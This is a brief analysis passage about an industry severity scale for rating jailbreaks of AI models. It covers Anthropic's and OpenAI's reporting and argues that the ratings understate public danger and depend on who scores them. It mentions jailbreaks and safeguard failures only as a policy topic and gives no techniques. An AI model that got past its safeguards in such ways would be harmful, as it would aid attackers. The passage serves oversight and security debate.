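A shared severity scale helps a company decide which reports to handle first. Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. In September it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, which does not rule out one rated high. OpenAI said the same month that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating.

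The scale is less useful for judging how much danger the public faces. It measures each jailbreak against what attackers already have, so the ratings fall as other powerful models become available or lose their safeguards. Every company could truthfully report that the latest jailbreak of its model added little to what attackers could already do, even as attackers as a group became much more capable.

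Ratings also depend on who makes them, because scoring capability gain means testing competing models and judging whether the results would help an expert. In a dispute like the one in June, a government would have more reason to trust the provider's rating if independent testers could reproduce it.
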